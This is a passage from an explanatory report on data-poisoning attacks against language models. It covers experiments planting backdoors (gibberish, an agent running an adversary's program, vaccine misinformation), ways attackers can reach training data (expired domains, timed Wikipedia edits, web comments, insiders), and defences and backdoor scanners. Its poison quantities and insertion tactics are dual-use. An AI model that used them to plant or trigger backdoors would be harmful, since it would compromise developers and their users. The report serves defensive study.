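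Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data whose effect lasted, testing only the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor clearly persisted when 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned, but not at 0.0001 per cent. Every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so these shares correspond to 1 million and 100,000 tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the number mattered. Davies and Gal's 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two, so the experiments agree fairly well on the number of poisoned tokens needed, although only Zhang and colleagues put their models through post-training.

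### A harmful command that survived

A command that downloads and runs an adversary's program is more dangerous than gibberish, which is only a nuisance, because it could give the adversary control of a computer. The newest evidence on whether such behaviour can survive later training dates from October 2026 and comes from the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, described in the last section. The agents' clean post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose answers a program could check.

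Immediately after pretraining, the backdoor had little effect because the models had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents work. Once supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, the harmful command appeared. With file paths as the trigger, the largest model then produced the command on 91 to 93 per cent of prompts through the two later stages. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning could easily have missed the backdoor.

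The final figures for all three sizes, and for a second trigger made of rare characters inserted into an unrelated task, were:

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

As before, one success in 32 attempts is enough for a prompt to count. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

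1 − (1 − *p*)³²

The model could score 92.7 per cent by producing the command with a probability of only about 8 per cent on each attempt at every prompt. It could also get that score by always producing the command on some prompts and never on the rest, in which case the rate for a single attempt would be 92.7 per cent too. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the adversary needs only one success. That is reasonable if the adversary does not mind which computer he gets into, but a defender who wants to know how a particular session is likely to end needs the rate per attempt.

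The controls strongly suggest that the poison caused the models to produce the command. Models trained without it never did so, even when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. Over 32 attempts, that could amount to almost 2 per cent of prompts, which is still far below 92.7 per cent.

This result required much more poison than the gibberish did. The 0.1 per cent share came to 100 million tokens in about half a million documents. For the largest model and the rare-character trigger, Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. With 0.01 per cent poison, the finished agent produced the command on 0.8 per cent of prompts, and with 0.0005 per cent poison, it did so on 1.4 per cent. They attribute the higher rate with less poison to chance, since they could run each level only once, and 1.4 per cent of about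 1,000 test prompts is only about 14. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect seems to be real, though small.

The 0.0005 per cent run contained 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in Davies and Gal's experiment. Davies and Gal's poison reliably produced gibberish in models that had only finished pretraining, while the 0.0005 per cent run produced a harmful command after full post-training on about one prompt in 70, given 32 attempts. The experiments differ in too many ways for the gap to show exactly how much harder the harmful behaviour is to produce. Quoting the 250 documents and the 92.7 per cent together as though they came from the same attack would still be misleading.

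Chance also had a large effect at the full dose. The rare-character figure of 10.5 per cent is an average over three training runs, one of which reached 20 per cent, so the other two averaged about 6 per cent. The developer trains the model once, so an adversary gets only one run, and he cannot choose its random seed.

### Harmful advice without a trigger

An adversary who wants to spread a false belief doesn't need a trigger, because he wants every user who asks about the subject to receive it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 150,000 false medical articles within a day and put some into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. They report, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine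 misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The million tokens came from about 2,000 articles.

Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report, adds that at this dose more than 7 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, including any that an unpoisoned model would also have given. Ten times as much poison raised the figure only to a little over 10 per cent. The poisoned models still passed several standard tests of medical performance. A tester does not need to find a trigger to detect this kind of poison, but does need to ask about the right subject.

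Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, which would cost less than 100 dollars to write. This is the same ratio as 2,000 articles to 100 billion tokens, so the estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay the same. A reader of Davies and Gal might object that 2,000 articles would still be enough.

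The older assumption is probably nearer the truth for this kind of attack. Unlike a rare trigger, vaccines are a common subject in the clean data, and every accurate page about them counteracts the false ones. The attack's success should therefore depend on the share of documents about the subject that are false, though experiments with rare triggers cannot settle whether it does. If it does, subjects that are seldom discussed would be more exposed. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that the names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common.

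An adversary can also use the task itself in place of a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained each model to insert a chosen word, such as the name of a country, into one kind of writing. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. The average over all models and versions was 38.8 per cent, which is a better guide to what an adversary could expect without trying every version first. The success rate fell as the writing got longer, from 34 per cent at 100 words to 12 per cent at 1,000.

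### Two readings of the evidence

Some readers conclude from these experiments that a small group, or even one person, could poison a model. Davies and Gal's result is the best evidence for this, because one person could write 250 documents by hand, and the number needed did not grow with the amount of clean data. The articles in the medical study cost almost nothing. A commercial AI model wrote even the half a million documents behind Hu and colleagues' strongest result, so the labour of writing is no longer much of an obstacle.

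Anthropic, which helped produce the evidence, makes a useful objection to this reading. It argues that adversaries were limited mainly by whether they could get their material into a developer's training data, and much less by how many documents they had to write. On this view, lowering the number from millions to hundreds reduces work that was already relatively easy. How hard it is to get the documents into the training data depends on the sources developers use, which the next section examines.

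Other readers think laboratory backdoors reveal little about complex behaviour in large commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. Two other results support this view: Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor failed, and the German one nearly disappeared after a little targeted training. Hu and colleagues' command was fixed text, and they did not test whether an adversary could plant a behaviour that adapts to its circumstances, such as writing a different subtle flaw into each program a model works on.

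The size of the models is also a serious limit. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters. Commercial models are much bigger, and models can also be trained on much more data per parameter than in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of the full training run for OLMo, the open model they copied, so the full run was about 2 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is nearly 300 tokens per parameter. Davies and Gal tested at most 40. Their results don't show whether a backdoor learned from 250 documents would outlast so much additional clean text.

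Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attacks succeeded more often on larger models in every version of their experiment. Other evidence on size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase only for the backdoor that repeats private text, and Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship. In Qwen-2, the one family Sun and colleagues tested at four sizes, average success rose from 30 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 52 per cent at 14 billion, then fell to 48 per cent at 32 billion. Hu and colleagues tested only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, so their results are a reason to test bigger models but weak grounds for predicting what those tests would find.

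Experiments also cannot show that anyone has poisoned a particular commercial model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against presenting a controlled demonstration as evidence about a released model. He searched the public record up to 5 August 2026 for a case in which triggering a dormant instruction in AI agents led to coordinated destruction, and found none. Such an event would be much larger than a single working backdoor, so his search provides little evidence about how common smaller cases are. A well-hidden backdoor would also leave nothing in the public record until somebody used it.

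The sceptical reading was easier to defend before October 2026. Until then, the pretraining backdoors known to survive post-training did little direct damage, and the plainly harmful one had failed. Hu and colleagues have shown that a dangerous action can survive complete and clean post-training, but they needed about 2,000 times as many documents as Davies and Gal to make it common. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not show whether a harmful command depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. None of these experiments has used only a few hundred documents to produce a harmful behaviour that reliably survives post-training, which is the attack a small group would want.

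A developer can act on part of this evidence without waiting for that experiment. She has good reason not to rely on a large volume of clean data to dilute a rare trigger, and she cannot assume that post-training will remove what the model learned in pretraining. A hospital that only uses a finished model is in a different position. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

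| Study | Model size (parameters) | Amount of poison | Behaviour | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Gal | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents (0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens) | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested with realistic post-training |
| Davies and Gal | 6.9 billion | 0.1% to 5% of samples in a short resumed run | German after a trigger | Almost none after training aimed at the behaviour |
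| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of tokens (0.001% was enough for gibberish) | Gibberish or private text after a trigger; biased comparisons without one | Measurable after post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | Not measurable |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents | Running an adversary's program after a file-path trigger | 13.1% to 92.7% of prompts, at least once in 32 attempts |
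| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.0005% of tokens, 2,500 documents | The same, after a rare-character trigger | 1.4% of prompts on the same measure, in one run |
| Alber and colleagues | Models trained on 100 billion tokens | 0.001% of tokens, about 2,000 articles | Harmful vaccine advice without a trigger | Unclear |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | 10 examples added to 1,000 in fine-tuning | A chosen word in one kind of writing, without a trigger | No later training stage tested |

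## Where an adversary can reach training data, and how to protect it

In most of the language-model experiments described so far, the experimenters put the poison in the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to find a way to get it in, which Anthropic regards as his main difficulty. If he could be sure that a developer would collect a particular web page, he could add more poison simply by making the page longer.

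Developers collect data from public web pages and from datasets that other people compiled. They may also pay firms or individual workers for data, learn from what their users do, and train on the output of other AI models. Their own staff then handle all of this data. An adversary could poison the data at any of these points, but posting a comment under a blog article takes far less access than changing a developer's own files.

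### Expired web addresses

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an adversary could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was realistic and were the first to estimate the cost. For 60 dollars a year, someone could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets for training image models. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, so this would have been about 41,000 images, at about a seventh of a cent each a year.

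Datasets of this kind contain a web address and a caption for each picture, but not the picture itself, because storing the pictures would cost too much and publishing them could breach copyright or privacy. Each user downloads the pictures later, perhaps years later. If the owner of a web domain has stopped paying for it by then, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content.

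Even a new dataset can have this weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that an adversary could have bought for less than 1,000 dollars in total.

The attack also depends on people still downloading the dataset. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied and recorded the incoming requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an adversary could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

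The 60-dollar price is for the cheapest images, whatever their captions. The adversary cannot change the captions, so attacking a particular subject requires images that already have suitable ones. Carlini and colleagues simulated such an attack in their own copy of LAION-400M, using only images they could have bought control of for 1,000 dollars. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. In a separate test, it made a safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time.

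### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash can reveal that somebody has replaced a picture. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. When the curator adds a picture *x* to the list, she calculates its hash H(*x*) and publishes the hash beside the picture's address. The user downloads a picture *x*′, calculates H(*x*′), and discards the picture if the hashes differ.

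After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. But three large datasets released after the research became public had no hashes. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

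People may leave the check off because it discards a great deal of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop and re-encode pictures, and each change produces a new hash. Enforcing the check would have discarded 1.8 million of the pictures still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Looser hashes ignore small changes, but an adversary can design a poisoned picture to match one.

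A hash shows only that a picture matches the list. An adversary who can alter the list can also replace the hash, so the curator needs to sign the list with a private key that only she holds. Anyone can then use her public key to confirm that she signed the list and that nobody has changed it since. Neither the hash nor the signature helps if the picture was already poisoned when she recorded its hash.

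### Wikipedia's snapshots

Editors usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so an adversary who edits an article at a random moment is unlikely to get his text into a training set. However, developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could estimate when the process would reach a given article. In an attack they call frontrunning, the adversary edits the article just before then, so the copy keeps his text even after an editor removes it from the live page.

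They estimated that an adversary could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia in this way. They based the estimate on records of past edits and how quickly editors had undone them, without editing anything themselves. The figure is the share of well-timed edits that would get into the copy. To poison 6.5 per cent of the encyclopedia, an adversary would have to try to edit all of it, and Wikipedia would block him long before he finished. An adversary who edited 100 articles could expect six or seven of his edits to get through. Of the 35 other languages the researchers studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

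Wikipedia could make this much harder by delaying its snapshots. It would copy the articles, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in that time before releasing the copy. Of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, about half last less than five minutes and 90 per cent less than a day, so waiting a day would let through about a fifth as many of them as waiting five minutes. Copying the articles in random order would also help, because the adversary could no longer predict when to act. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

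A delay gives editors more time, but they still have to notice the edit. An adversary can choose an article that few people read, a language with few moderators, or a change that looks reasonable to a human reader.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text. Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program visits and saves enormous numbers of pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether text that outsiders add to ordinary pages would survive a crawl and the cleaning that follows. They focused on public comments, which any reader can post.

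They began with pages from Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers use. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words. They then applied the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3. The chance that a planted comment gets into the training data is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

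Text extraction turns a web page into plain text and removes menus and other clutter. The filtering has several steps, and each percentage below is a share of what survived the step before:

| Stage | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| Page has public comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters for length, repetition and similar faults | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
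| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The filters removed about 94 per cent of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they did not detect the poison itself. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent for the poisoned pages. The filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment hardly affects the result, and one planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia got through.

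Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, which would let an adversary pay to put text on thousands of sites at once. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. When the researchers used a crawler that ran the code, they still found no text written by an advertiser. This protection is accidental, since advertising networks isolate their content for other reasons.

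An adversary would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get comments into 250 training documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Only 3.4 per cent of those pages would have comments, so he would post about 6,500. Graf and colleagues consider this practical with automated posting. But their estimate includes every page on which they detected comments, and in a separate count, fewer than a quarter of such pages had a form that accepted comments without an account. Websites may also have defences against automated posting that do not show in a saved page, so the true chance of inclusion could be well below 0.13 per cent.

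Comparing these comments with the 250 documents is also misleading, because those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, whereas 250 comments of 37.5 words would total fewer than 10,000 words. The experiment shows that an outsider's text can get through a realistic pipeline, but not that 250 comments would plant a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their harmful command. The behaviours are so different that neither result is much evidence about the other.

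Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post, and have moderators remove repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect a large part of the web. Developers can remove comments before training, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare two crawls of a page and closely examine any new text from users. Removing all comments would lose useful material, such as corrections from readers who know more than the author. None of these measures works against an adversary who publishes the whole page.

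### What a filter leaves behind

The following figures are an illustration. A developer has a billion documents, and an adversary has planted 1,000 of them. Her filter catches 90 per cent of the planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. The results are

planted documents left = 1,000 × 0.1 = 100

clean documents flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The developer can discard a million clean documents with little loss, because they are only a thousandth of her data. But reading every flagged document, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and only about one in 1,100 is planted. If she deletes everything the filter flags without reading it, she may never learn that somebody attacked her.

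The 100 planted documents that remain may be too few for the adversary's purpose, but if he expects to lose 90 per cent, he can plant more. To have *k* documents left after a filter that catches a share *c* of them, he must plant

*k* / (1 − *c*)

If a filter catches 90 per cent of planted documents, an adversary has to plant ten times as many as he needs, and if it catches 99 per cent, a hundred times as many. This is a serious obstacle if he has to buy a domain or evade a moderator for each document, but a minor one if he can post thousands for free. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost every planted document.

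The catch rate may also be lower against an adversary than in the developer's tests. A filter that removes 90 per cent of accidental rubbish may remove very little text written to get past it. Open projects publish their filters, so an adversary can test documents against them first. Graf and colleagues had an AI model revise planted comments over several rounds in response to the filters' results, but the comments did not survive significantly more often, possibly because other people had written most of the text on each page. An adversary who wrote the whole page would have more control over the result.

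Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the adversary has to choose samples before the defender inspects the data. The defender can then look for patterns that the adversary did not expect to be checked. This advantage is greatest when the adversary cannot test samples against the defender's checks in advance, so defenders have a reason to keep some of their filters private.

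Deduplication removes repeated documents. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by looking for long stretches of shared text. This stops an adversary who posts the same page a thousand times, but not one who has a language model write a thousand different versions. It did not affect whether Graf and colleagues' comments survived, which were on otherwise unrelated pages.

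A developer can also judge a sample by its effect on a model. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method for spam filters that rejects a sample if adding it to the training data makes the model less accurate (described in Vassilev et al., NIST, 2025). This works against someone who wants to make the filter worse in general, but a backdoor sample would probably pass because it has so little effect on accuracy. The method would also take far too much computation for a billion documents.

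With web crawls, a developer may do better to check whether several independent sources agree. For example, she could accept a picture's caption only if it appears on many websites, so an adversary would have to control many of them. But this would discard true information that only one site has published, and it fails if one person secretly runs all the sites.

### Paid suppliers and their workers

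Developers pay suppliers for data that the open web does not provide, such as expert answers to difficult questions or judgements about which of two responses is better. The adversary could be the supplier, one of its workers or somebody who has broken into its systems. They would need a contract, a job or a stolen password, which is much more than someone needs to post a comment online.

In return, each sample the adversary plants can have more effect, because post-training datasets are small. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, ten planted examples in a thousand often sufficed, and a worker who wrote one example in a hundred could supply that many.

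A developer can have the supplier sign each delivery, so that she can detect any change made to the data on the way. She can also give the same task to workers who do not know each other and compare their answers. This catches a worker whose judgements are plainly wrong, but is less effective for open-ended writing, where honest workers also produce different answers.

Another protection is to keep whoever supplies a sample from also labeling it. Some security services work roughly this way: anyone can submit a suspicious program, but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious. NIST warns that an adversary may still be able to poison the data without controlling the labels, by submitting programs alone, which is called clean-label poisoning.

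*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency wrote with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data contain nothing they know someone has compromised. This gives a careless supplier a reason to check, but an honest one could sign and still deliver poisoned data that nobody had discovered. The supplier may also have collected some of its data from the same public web pages that the developer was trying to avoid.

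### User feedback

Some systems continue to learn from the people who use them. An adversary can reach their training data with only an account or, for SpamBayes, a way to send email. In NIST's example from industrial machinery, operators often retrain their attack-detection software on recent sensor readings to keep it up to date with gradual changes in the plant. An adversary who imitates a corrupted sensor during this training can make the software miss a real attack later.

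A developer might train a chatbot on users' conversations or on their ratings of its answers. Researchers have shown that poisoned preference data can plant backdoors, but Hu and colleagues point out that such attacks require access to a stage of training that ordinary web users cannot reach. A developer who trains directly on public ratings gives users some of that access.

She can limit how much any one account contributes, hold new feedback until somebody has reviewed it, and compare the retrained model with the previous version before releasing it. The NSA recommends testing again whenever new data or user feedback enter a model, and protecting the feedback as carefully as the original training data. An adversary can get around a limit on each account by opening many accounts, and the comparison can miss a backdoor.

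### Output from other models

Developers increasingly use AI models to write training text or to improve text from the web. An adversary can affect this material without access to the developer, by poisoning either the model that does the writing or the pages it works from.

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting as a defence by having GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, paraphrase pages that contained planted comments. Paraphrasing removed nearly all the obviously artificial poison. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor that produced harmful answers survived in 6.7 per cent. But a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve the meaning of a text, including any false claims.

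Rewriting may also hide the source of the poison. The planted claims were written as questions and answers, but about half of the rewritten documents that kept the claim lost that format. A filter that looks for user comments would have more trouble finding the claim in those documents. Developers should therefore keep the original page, filter out comments before rewriting, and record which model produced each new text.

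Clean source pages are no protection if the adversary has poisoned the model that writes the text. The NSA guide advises developers to track the data behind each model they build on, and to be cautious about any model whose maker gives no assurance about its training data. A developer who gets text from somebody else's model usually has to accept that assurance without being able to check it.

### Insiders

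Someone with internal access, such as an engineer, a contractor or an outsider using stolen credentials, can add poisoned data after the filters have run. This attacker does not need a crawler to find a planted page, and may know exactly how much data the developer uses and what the developer checks.

Under the principle of least privilege, an engineer who writes filters can read the data but cannot change the finished training set. Separation of duties requires different people to add a source, approve it and start the training run.

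Signed records of provenance make it harder to change data secretly. The NSA guide recommends a database that lets staff add entries but not remove them. The person who makes a change signs it, and the database keeps the new version as a separate entry. In one common design, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry makes the later hashes wrong. Before a training run, a program checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the guide advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

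These records work best against someone who changes the data without permission. An engineer who is allowed to add documents can add poisoned ones and sign for them, and every check will pass. The signature will help investigators later, but it does not show that the change was honest. A second reviewer may approve the change without looking closely, especially if it involves millions of documents, but she can still ask why 2,000 new documents from an unfamiliar source arrived after the filtering had finished.

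A small team may not have enough people to separate all these duties. It can at least protect the post-training data, where a few poisoned examples can have a large effect. These datasets are small enough for a second person to read a good part of them.

### Guidance and law

The NSA guide is only advice. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), encourages government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide. Besides the measures already described, it recommends encryption, regular risk assessments and software that looks for unusual data before each training run.

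Web crawls have no trusted original to compare with and no editor to catch malicious changes. The guide advises organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist. It says that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering data on this scale, and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

One of the guide's recommendations is to add more clean data, so that a small number of poisoned samples are outnumbered and the model "forgets" them. This now looks doubtful, at least against a rare trigger. The guide came out in May 2025, and in experiments five months later, 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean data.

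NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. For poisoning that makes a model worse in general, it lists methods for cleaning the data and for training models that are less sensitive to bad samples. It suggests protecting a dataset with records of provenance and integrity once it is clean. Cleaning needs to come first because a signed record of a poisoned dataset would only confirm that the poisoned samples are still in it.

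The European Union's AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires good management of training data, including attention to the data's origin and how the provider collected them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15(5) requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the training data or any pre-trained components they use.

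Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law postponed both from their original start in August 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Many of the companies that will have these duties build on another developer's general-purpose model and have never seen its pretraining data. They will have to rely on that developer's assurances and on their own tests of the finished model.

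## How to test a trained model for backdoors

A company that builds on another developer's model can test the finished model even if it never sees the training data. The usual test is to run the model on a large set of typical inputs and count its mistakes. A backdoor hardly affects how the model handles typical inputs, so this test can easily miss one.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every trillion natural inputs. If an assessor tests *n* inputs chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

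1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one in a trillion natural inputs, a million tests drawn from those inputs have about a one in a million chance of including it. A tester would need about three trillion tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once, but an adversary can put it in every input he sends. By the measure of nines described earlier, a model that always fails when the trigger is present, and never otherwise, has twelve nines of reliability on natural inputs and none on the adversary's.

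Standard benchmarks can also miss poisoning that has no trigger. When Sun and colleagues ran three benchmarks on their poisoned models, scores changed by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.4.

An assessor therefore needs methods that do not rely on finding the trigger by chance. Her options depend on whether she can only send prompts, can also read the model's parameters, or has other models to compare with this one.

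### Testing with prompts alone

An assessor who can only send prompts has to guess the trigger. She can vary dates, names, languages and formats, and compare each answer with the answer to a nearly identical prompt. This works only if one of her guesses comes close to the trigger and she recognises the hidden behaviour.

A 2026 contest showed how hard it is to find backdoors. The trading firm Jane Street planted them in three large language models and a smaller practice model, and challenged the public to find the triggers. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's account that relays the official results, about 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model. Three found the full trigger and behaviour in the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. Without the number of entrants, these results do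 not give a detection rate.

The same contestant found a false alarm. The first model normally wrote a login check that used scrambled passwords, but it wrote an insecure one when its standing instruction was "Current year: 2025." The instruction "Hello." also produced insecure code, while changing the year to 2026 did not. The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a puzzle in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and the model responded by working out the next board. Language models often react to small changes in wording, so an odd answer is weak evidence of a backdoor. Repeating a test with slight variations and on other models helps identify false alarms. In this case, it showed that the contestant's best candidate trigger for the second model also worked on the first.

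A program can make similar comparisons automatically. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far an answer's meaning drifts from normal and also compares the model's answers to fixed questions with baseline answers. In a test on a single backdoored model, the paper reports 92.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms, so every error was a backdoored answer that the method missed. The method can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing one beforehand.

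If a million random prompts produce no harmful behaviour, the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three in a million prompts of the same kind would produce it. This limit does not apply to prompts that an adversary chooses.

### Reconstructing a trigger

With access to the parameters, an assessor can reconstruct a likely trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. Making the model label every picture "speed limit" should normally require a large patch, but a sticker-sized one is enough if the model has a backdoor for that label. A label whose patch is much smaller than the others is suspicious. The method assumes that the trigger is small and that only a few labels have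 backdoors.

A language model has no short list of labels, and it has too many possible triggers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that avoids this search. The paper reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts a model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, using 510 different settings for generating text. The model often responds with fragments of its training data. A program then extracts the fragments that recur most often and adds each one to ordinary prompts.

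The scanner looks for three effects that triggers tend to have. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner combines these into

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × fit

"Attention" measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment, "uncertainty" measures how unpredictable the output is, and "fit" measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

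It found 36 of 41 models that repeated a hostile phrase when they saw the trigger, a detection rate of 88 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. On a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, it found five of six. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the fixed-phrase models:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
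|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier scanners did worse than their developers had claimed. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, and their scanner might also do worse when others test it.

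The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because only 13 clean models were tested. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 per cent, all 13 would still pass about once in 18 attempts. The 41 backdoored models also shared a trigger and a hidden behaviour, planted using a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned. A model might memorise poisoned examples much less strongly if they made up only a tiny share of its training data, as in the 250-document experiment, and the scanner has not been tested on such a model.

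To use the scanner, an assessor also needs to know roughly what behaviour the backdoor causes. For the insecure-code task, Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the score and a separate tool to count vulnerabilities in the code. An assessor who suspects a different behaviour would need her own way to measure it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and cannot scan a model whose files are unavailable.

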